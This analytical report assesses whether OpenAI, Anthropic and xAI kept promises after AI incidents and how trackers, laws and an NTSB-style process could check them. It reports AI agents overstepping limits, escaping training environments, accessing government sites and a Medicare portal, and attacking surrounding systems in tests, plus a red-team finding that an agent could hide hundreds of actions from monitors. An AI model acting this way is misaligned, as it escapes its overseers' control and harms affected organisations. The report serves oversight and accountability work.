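OpenAI resumed frontier model training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the day of the escape. Condon dates the decision to halt to Friday, September 25, so the wider pause may have lasted only six days. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and tightened its network. It also reported that its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

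OpenAI also made a bigger change, which it described on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and the models practise on stored copies of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that the restriction will last until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI didn't explain what those improvements would be.

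According to its own evidence, OpenAI kept its promise to add safeguards before resuming. The wording made this fairly easy because it let OpenAI alone decide when it was confident enough to resume. OpenAI also acted on its September 1 statement about slowing down. Training offline is a firmer commitment than either statement, because an invited engineer could test it by trying to reach the internet. It may also be expensive to keep, because OpenAI sells agents that browse the web and use apps, which gives it a commercial reason to train them on live websites and apps.

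OpenAI's disclosures in September included older incidents from the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one case, they took information that the Securities and Exchange Commission had already made public and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. These events took place before OpenAI had finished its fixes, so they are poor evidence of whether the fixes worked.

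The same caution applies to the lawsuit California brought in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, as calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Even if the state proves that number, it will still matter how many came after August.

### How much OpenAI monitors

From July 21 to August 11, just before OpenAI expanded its monitoring of its AI agents, two outside researchers tested the system. One was from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the other was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They could read OpenAI's code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen employees. They wanted to find out what share of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could switch the monitoring off (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's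 Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

METR estimated that 75–94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. It also found several weaknesses, one of which an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its recent actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't verified this.

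The reviewers' estimate is the best independent figure on OpenAI's monitoring, but it describes the system on July 21, before the August promises. On September 3, OpenAI said it had introduced "universal monitoring" of complete sessions for Astra and similar models. An increase in coverage from between 75% and 94% to nearly everything would be a real improvement, and it is plausible because OpenAI was already extending the system during the review. The verdict on the promise of wider monitoring is still "cannot be checked", because the only outside measurement was made before the promise.

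OpenAI received a 61-page report, but according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The reviewers weren't allowed to disclose what it had removed.

METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack, but with less time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the three researchers two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. There was so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. They could study what OpenAI's agents had done in July but could not confirm that the fixes would work, since OpenAI was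 still making them.

### Better-behaved models

The training part of the plan is the hardest to assess because OpenAI didn't quantify promises such as more safety data, broader tests and stronger penalties for cheating. It did publish one result directly relevant to the attack. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the July test, along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, took that chance in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

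OpenAI's post reports no attempts but doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't tell how low the true rate is likely to be. By a standard rule of thumb, no attempts in 50 tests could mean a true rate of up to about 6%, while no attempts in 1,000 could mean a rate of up to about 0.3%. That difference matters for a company that runs huge numbers of agent sessions.

A good score for one finished model is also weak evidence of how the next one will behave. The model that escaped in September was a research model still in training. That month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model exceeded its authority more often. The promise to improve the models' behaviour "cannot be checked" as a whole, although the decision to shelve Astra counts in OpenAI's favour.

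### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, in this case that a training run is safe enough to go ahead. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can point to any weak step.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims about OpenAI's models that Apollo Research is going to examine. They show how such an argument might look:

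- Training didn't encourage the models to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests don't provoke them into it.
- They haven't attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- The monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use shows very little if the monitors can't recognise subversion. OpenAI admitted that Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for catching misbehaviour, which weakens both claims.

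In November, OpenAI described its outside assessments as "complementing our safety cases". That suggests the safety cases exist, at least in draft, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has ever delayed a training run because its safety case was too weak. The verdict is "cannot be checked". OpenAI could change that by publishing the safety case for a single run, including the standard it had to meet but omitting sensitive evidence.

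### The Medicare portal

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it discovered they were involved. It took much longer to tell the Australian government that its models had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On October 6, OpenAI admitted that it had handled this badly. The Geek reports that the models reached Australian government sites during internal training and testing, and that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised.

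In its August plan, OpenAI had addressed this sort of failure by promising a protocol that would settle who decides on important steps after an incident, including "affected-party notifications where appropriate". That wording lets OpenAI judge what is appropriate and sets no time limit. If OpenAI had promised to notify every affected organisation within, say, 72 hours of finding unauthorised access, the Australian government could have told at once whether the company had broken its promise.

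By October 23, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. This is decent evidence that someone at the company now has the job of notifying them, but it doesn't show how long each organisation waited to be told. OpenAI's admission came six weeks after it published the plan, but the protocol is internal, so outsiders can't tell whether it was in force when the company should have called Canberra. The verdict on this promise is "cannot be checked", though the one case with a known outcome counts against OpenAI.

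### Anthropic's breaches and fixes

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some as far back as April. The two companies then seemed to respond differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on August 14, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

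The difference was smaller than it first appeared, because Anthropic had also stopped some of its work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, Anthropic said that it had halted its external cyber evaluations, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and reassigned about 150 engineers. The August 14 statement may still have been accurate, since pausing some training environments is narrower than pausing a whole model.

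Most of that list describes steps Anthropic says it had already taken, and outsiders have only the company's word for them. To confirm the halt, they would need to see its test records, including what had to change before any test could restart. It is just as hard to confirm that 150 engineers were moved, and moving them does not by itself achieve the goal. The verdict on these measures is "cannot be checked".

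In early September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. This does not show that the fixes had failed within days, because the incident itself could easily have happened in the spring or summer. Anthropic took more than three months to disclose the earliest of the first three breaches. A company that searches its old records after a scandal will also find more old incidents, so a late discovery is a sign that it is looking.

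The fourth incident counts as a recurrence only if the breach happened after Anthropic changed its tests. If it happened earlier, it belongs with the other three and isn't evidence of whether the fixes worked. The disclosure date doesn't establish when the breach happened, and without that date it would be wrong to treat the incident as a failure of the August measures.

### Evaluators inside the companies

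Most of these promises were rated "cannot be checked" because the evidence is inside the companies. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators to work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

Evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this argument, but the facts support it. OpenAI didn't intend to release the prototype behind most of the attack, so that prototype would never have reached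 a pre-release test.

Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with the evaluator SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face. As of that date, Anthropic had kept its pledge. The evidence is its own statement, but lying would have been risky because the company named a partner that could publicly contradict it.

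METR published findings about Anthropic three weeks later, but they don't show how the new arrangement works. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's work had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it. METR had what it called unprecedented access to internal data, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report the acceleration. The embedded team could face the same limit.

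OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four organisations. The table shows the organisations' work, as described by ITPro, and the limits Mother Jones found in the announcements.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits on its access or role |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
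| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI doesn't define; the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

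Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to be careful with the magazine's tone. But the limits are in the announcements themselves, and other critics largely agreed. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages.

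The omission of Slack matters because an evaluator with access to the channel where testers discussed sycophancy in April 2025 could have reported the testers' objection before the launch.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. These are reasonable points about a new kind of work, and the four organisations are credible choices, but an employee doesn't need the company's approval to talk to a colleague about a problem. OpenAI partly kept its pledge by bringing in outside evaluators within about two months, but it gave them less access than Altman had promised. Thezvi reaches a similar conclusion and notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. The accord,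 a voluntary agreement from late September, requires only independent assessment.

Apollo's terms improve on those of the summer review in one respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The rule is stricter for anything an employee says, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may tell readers. Apollo's six researchers have four months, so if they started when OpenAI announced the agreements, they will finish in mid-March 2027.

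## Who checks whether the promises are kept

The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic study models and safeguards. As the companies describe the work, nobody is assigned to check old postmortems to see which fixes the company made. Several organisations track AI incidents, changes to company policies or general safety practice, but no established public tracker lists the promises companies make after incidents and records whether each was kept. At least one hobby website labels AI companies' promises "kept" or "unclear", but its examples include a spending plan and a forecast about artificial general intelligence, which aren't fixes.

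### Trackers of incidents and documents

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, gathers news reports and other accounts of harm under one number for each incident. It is useful for finding recurrences. Its editors can file a company's official response with the incident, but they don't follow up on each fix in that response. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. This method is better at finding incidents than at tracking promises, because the press has usually stopped covering an incident by the time a promised fix is due.

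Other projects measure openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, started at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 indicators. Wang and colleagues explain that these cover what went into a model, what it can do and how people use it. A company could score well on these indicators without disclosing what it changed after a failure.

Open Terms Archive has checked 56 policy documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025, and keeps each version. Comparing versions would reveal the sort of unannounced rewriting that Zhu found in safety frameworks. Terms of service rarely contain promises to fix problems, but the same method would work on postmortems and release notes.

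The Midas Project, a watchdog group, comes closer to tracking promises. Sixteen companies promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to adopt policies for judging severe risks from their models. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. The group also runs Watchtower, a dashboard that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations.

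Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes one of Watchtower's cases. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule didn't apply to a model for coding. Promises made after incidents need this kind of check, but Watchtower covers the policies companies write in advance.

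*Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, collects broken promises and inconsistent statements by AI companies and their leaders. Because it lists only failures, it can't show how often companies keep their promises. For example, it would not include OpenAI's parental controls, which arrived three days before their deadline.

Trackers also go out of date. The Future of Life Institute says that two projects by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, inspired its own work, and that he last updated both in September 2025.

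### The AI Safety Index

The institute's own AI Safety Index is the only one of these projects that regularly grades how companies respond to harm. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade. Anthropic got the highest, a C+.

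One of the two new indicators is "Major Safety Incidents & Response". Its stated purpose is to assess whether a company's products caused harm, and whether the company disclosed the harm and took corrective action. The evidence is written as prose and does not list promises or give the status of each.

The entry on xAI shows why such a check is useful. On January 15, 2026, during the scandal over sexualised images, xAI announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Investigators then found that the separate Grok app would still make such images, which people could post on X. xAI's statement covered only the account on X, so the finding shows that the fix was too narrow but doesn't prove that the statement was false.

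The entry on OpenAI, which covers a 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, is less conclusive. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier, and employees had reportedly recommended telling the police. After the shooting, OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring users to police and promised stronger notification procedures and a direct contact for Canadian law enforcement. The institute doesn't report whether OpenAI had kept either promise by June.

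The institute does not mention most of the promises examined in earlier sections. It mentions the withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update, but only because OpenAI cited that withdrawal as proof that it can withdraw a model quickly. The xAI entry omits the three promises the company made in May 2025.

Even a careful entry would hardly affect a company's overall grade. The incident indicator is one of nine in its domain, and the domain is one of six, so with equal weights the indicator would make up about 2% of the grade. Raising a company from an F to an A on it would add 0.07 points to the overall grade, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

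The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received the lowest score, objects that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. These are reasons to be careful with the grades, but they matter less for the evidence sheets, where readers can follow the links and judge for themselves.

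In the index's best-known finding about promises, the institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies didn't make these pledges after an incident, but the finding matters for any future tracker because someone who reads only the current policy won't see that a promise was removed.

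### A scoring method that already exists

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments shows one way to turn loosely worded promises into a scorecard. Companies made these eight voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing, security and watermarking. The team used 30 indicators, each with an exact excerpt from the commitments and criteria for a "yes". Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

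OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. Part of that gap may be due to differences in how much the companies publish.

The team published every score with its justification, which lets readers catch mistakes. For example, the 17% average for protecting model weights appears elsewhere in the paper as 22.9%. Three companies met two of the three indicators, eleven met none, and the remaining two can have met only one each. The average is therefore (3 × 66.7 + 2 × 33.3) / 16, or 16.7%, so 17% is correct.

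The method would need several changes before anyone could use it on postmortems:

- **Outside evidence.** The researchers excluded journalism and independent tests. On those terms, OpenAI's alerts to parents would be judged without Common Sense Media's finding that they often failed to arrive.
- **A label for promises that don't apply.** Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they don't make audio or images at all.
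- **Evidence against a company.** Meta got credit for protecting children through its partnerships, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A tracker would have to weigh both.
- **Repeated scoring.** The study stopped at December 31, 2024, but a company can drop a fix later.

Wang and colleagues also recommend that six months after making commitments, companies publish a report on what they did about each one. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report publicly on its May 2025 promises by early November 2025.

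The work would be manageable. If a tracker followed 40 promises and two people each spent an hour on every promise four times a year, it would take 320 hours a year, or eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Finding the evidence would sometimes take much longer than an hour, but many promises could be checked by quickly looking at a web page.

### Lapses that outsiders found

For now, most checking is informal. Users and independent developers exposed the gaps in Grok's published prompts and measured Claude Code's decline. Journalists also compare releases with earlier pledges. In April 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that critics said it had promised to governments.

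Researchers can automate some of this checking. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests models on more than 400 social issues and tracks which ones they refuse to discuss. The researchers found evidence that it can detect policy changes a company hasn't announced. The same approach could show whether a promised change in a model's behaviour was still in place a year later.

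The most thorough recent example concerns Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, which a language model writes and edits. Readers can suggest corrections, and the model is supposed to approve or reject each one in a public log. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. In the site's first months, the model decided half of all suggestions within about three minutes.

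The researchers first wondered whether the model was avoiding sensitive topics. They suggested an edit with an uncontroversial fact, that SpaceX had gone public in June, and that suggestion got stuck too. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found that decisions had almost stopped after April 24. Spam was unlikely to be the cause, because 97% of the suggestions were factual updates, and the system had previously accepted about three-quarters of such updates.

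xAI might still have been changing articles out of public view. To test this, the researchers compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24, and found no change to the text of any of them. If those pages were a random sample, the share of articles that xAI had changed was probably below 0.6%. Archived pages are likely to be more popular than average, and popular pages should need more updates, which makes the result stronger.

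The public log was unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, many suggestions that Grokipedia had accepted appeared as rejected, even where the articles still contained the change. The researchers could see this because the Tow Center for Digital Journalism had saved earlier records. Anyone who tracks promises likewise needs to keep copies, because a company can change its own pages.

Grokipedia's halt in reviewing edits gives a fair idea of how outside checking works, although xAI hadn't made a promise after an earlier failure to keep the reviews going. Users complained on Reddit and X within weeks, but the full analysis appeared 103 days after the halt. The researchers established that the reviews had stopped, but they didn't know why or whether xAI planned to resume them.

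### What the law requires

Governments can demand documents that users and journalists can't get. But most new AI rules are about reporting incidents or following a safety framework, and few require anyone to check later whether the problem was fixed.

| Legal route | Follow-up on promised fixes | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None required in incident reports | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
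| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Reports on corrective measures, with updates under the code | No routine publication of incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028, which will help only if auditors examine past fixes | No audit results yet |
| US law on deceptive statements | Only if a case ends in an order that requires it | The complaint and the order, but few later compliance reports |

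Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to list the developer's fixes. The threshold for reporting is high. Deaths and injuries from a loss of control meet it, for example, but ChatGPT's flattery and Replit's deleted database would fall well short.

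The same law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A promise made after an incident could therefore become enforceable if the company wrote it into its framework. Nolan reports that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI rejected that reading of the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Gallagher points out that nobody independently verifies compliance and that the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

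The EU goes furthest on corrective measures. Under the AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and possible measures to address them, to the EU's AI Office. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice also agree to describe what they have done or intend to do in response, to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This follow-up is private and ends soon after the company considers the incident resolved, so a fix that the company dropped a year later might go unnoticed.

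The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 among the state laws that companies now have to consider. SB 315's audits could produce the independent evidence that many promises lack, provided that auditors look beyond the safety framework. Gallagher warns that an audit against a weak standard is easy to pass. An auditor might correctly find that a company had followed its framework without ever reading the postmortem in which it promised something stronger. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed a separate plan for third-party safety reviews, which raises the same question of what reviewers would check.

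General consumer law covers promises of any kind. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It can act most easily on a false claim that a fix is already running, and less easily on a hedged statement such as "we plan to".

The commission's history with Facebook shows that this route is powerful but slow. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook had broken its privacy promises, with an order requiring outside assessments every two years for 20 years. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The public could read the charges and the order, but most of what the assessors wrote stayed confidential. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that voluntary commitments and new laws on AI similarly favour confidential disclosure,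 and increasingly so.

### How the transportation board follows up

In September 2026 Sam Altman said that some accidents are unavoidable with new technology. According to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), he named two American agencies as models worth copying, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates crashes but doesn't regulate anyone. It can't order an airline or a railway to change, so it depends on recommendations and on public follow-up:

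1. After an investigation, the board addresses each recommendation to a named organisation and gives it a number.
2. The recipient replies with what it has done or plans to do. The Department of Transportation must answer within 90 days and explain any refusal, while companies answer voluntarily.
3. The board assesses the reply and assigns a status, such as "Open—Acceptable Response" or "Open—Unacceptable Response".
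4. The recommendation stays open until the board closes it, for example as "Closed—Acceptable Action" or "Closed—Unacceptable Action". Anyone can look up the status in a public database.

Two features would be especially valuable for AI. A recipient can't close its own file, and "open" is a public status, so a promise stays visible after news coverage ends.

The procedure can still be very slow. After two trains collided head-on in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for technology that would stop a train automatically when its crew made a mistake. The board kept pressing for such a system, but it took a law to get it installed. Congress made it mandatory in 2008, after another deadly collision, and railways finished the work in 2020.

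### Copying the procedure

A nonprofit could copy much of this without any new law. It would save the original postmortem, number each promise, write down what evidence would settle it, and ask the company to reply by a fixed date. On May 15, 2025, for example, xAI promised a 24/7 monitoring team. With a 90-day deadline, its reply would have been due on August 13. The nonprofit could have asked when the team had started, whether anyone was on duty at night, and who had the authority to pause Grok. Grok's antisemitic posts in July would have made those questions hard to avoid. If xAI had ignored them, the file would have stayed open with a note that the company hadn't answered, which is more informative than "cannot be checked".

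A nonprofit could not copy the board's legal powers. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. They say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. Under their proposal, the body would investigate only incidents that meet clear criteria, and certain confidential information would be protected.

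Such a body could also write its own recommendations, as the NTSB does. AI companies currently choose both the remedy and the wording, so even a perfect tracker would have to record vague phrases like "in some cases, we plan on". An investigator could instead recommend that two people approve every change to Grok's prompt and that xAI publish proof by a set date that this control is in place.

OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations required before deployment, but not follow-up on corrective measures. If companies had to report incidents anyway, adding follow-up would take little extra work, because the report could include numbered fixes and a date for the next update.

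### The risk that companies promise less

The main objection to detailed tracking is that it could punish the wrong companies. A company that made ten specific promises and broke two would look worse than one that promised nothing. Company lawyers would notice this, and the next postmortem might include an apology but no specific promises.

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. Suppose a company gains 2 points of goodwill by making a promise, loses 10 if it publicly breaks the promise, and thinks it has a 30% chance of failing to deliver. If outsiders notice only a fifth of failures, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.6 points, which is less than the 2 gained, so the promise is worth making. If a tracker catches every failure, the expected loss rises to 3 points and the company does not make the promise.

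Some evidence supports this worry. According to Gallagher, Anthropic had a detailed voluntary safety policy when SB 53 was about to take effect, but published a separate, thinner document to comply with the law. Her employer is a critic of the company, and Anthropic might describe its reasons differently. Still, a company that faces penalties for breaking promises has an obvious reason to make fewer of them.

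Some of the promises that tracking discourages would be no great loss, because a company that expects to break a promise shouldn't get goodwill for making it. It would be more serious to lose an ambitious promise from a company that would have tried hard to keep it. A tracker can reduce that risk by giving credit for partial delivery and by letting a company explain why it replaced one fix with a better one. The NTSB has a status for acceptable alternatives for this reason.

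A tracker can also penalize a company for staying silent. It could list the fixes that an incident seems to call for and record whether the company made no promise about each one, promised it or delivered it. In the example above, if the company lost 2 points for saying nothing, it would again be better off promising, because a fully tracked promise would lose it only 1 point overall. Someone credible would have to decide which fixes belong on the list. That is fairly easy for a deleted database, but experts could argue for months over how to stop a chatbot from flattering people.
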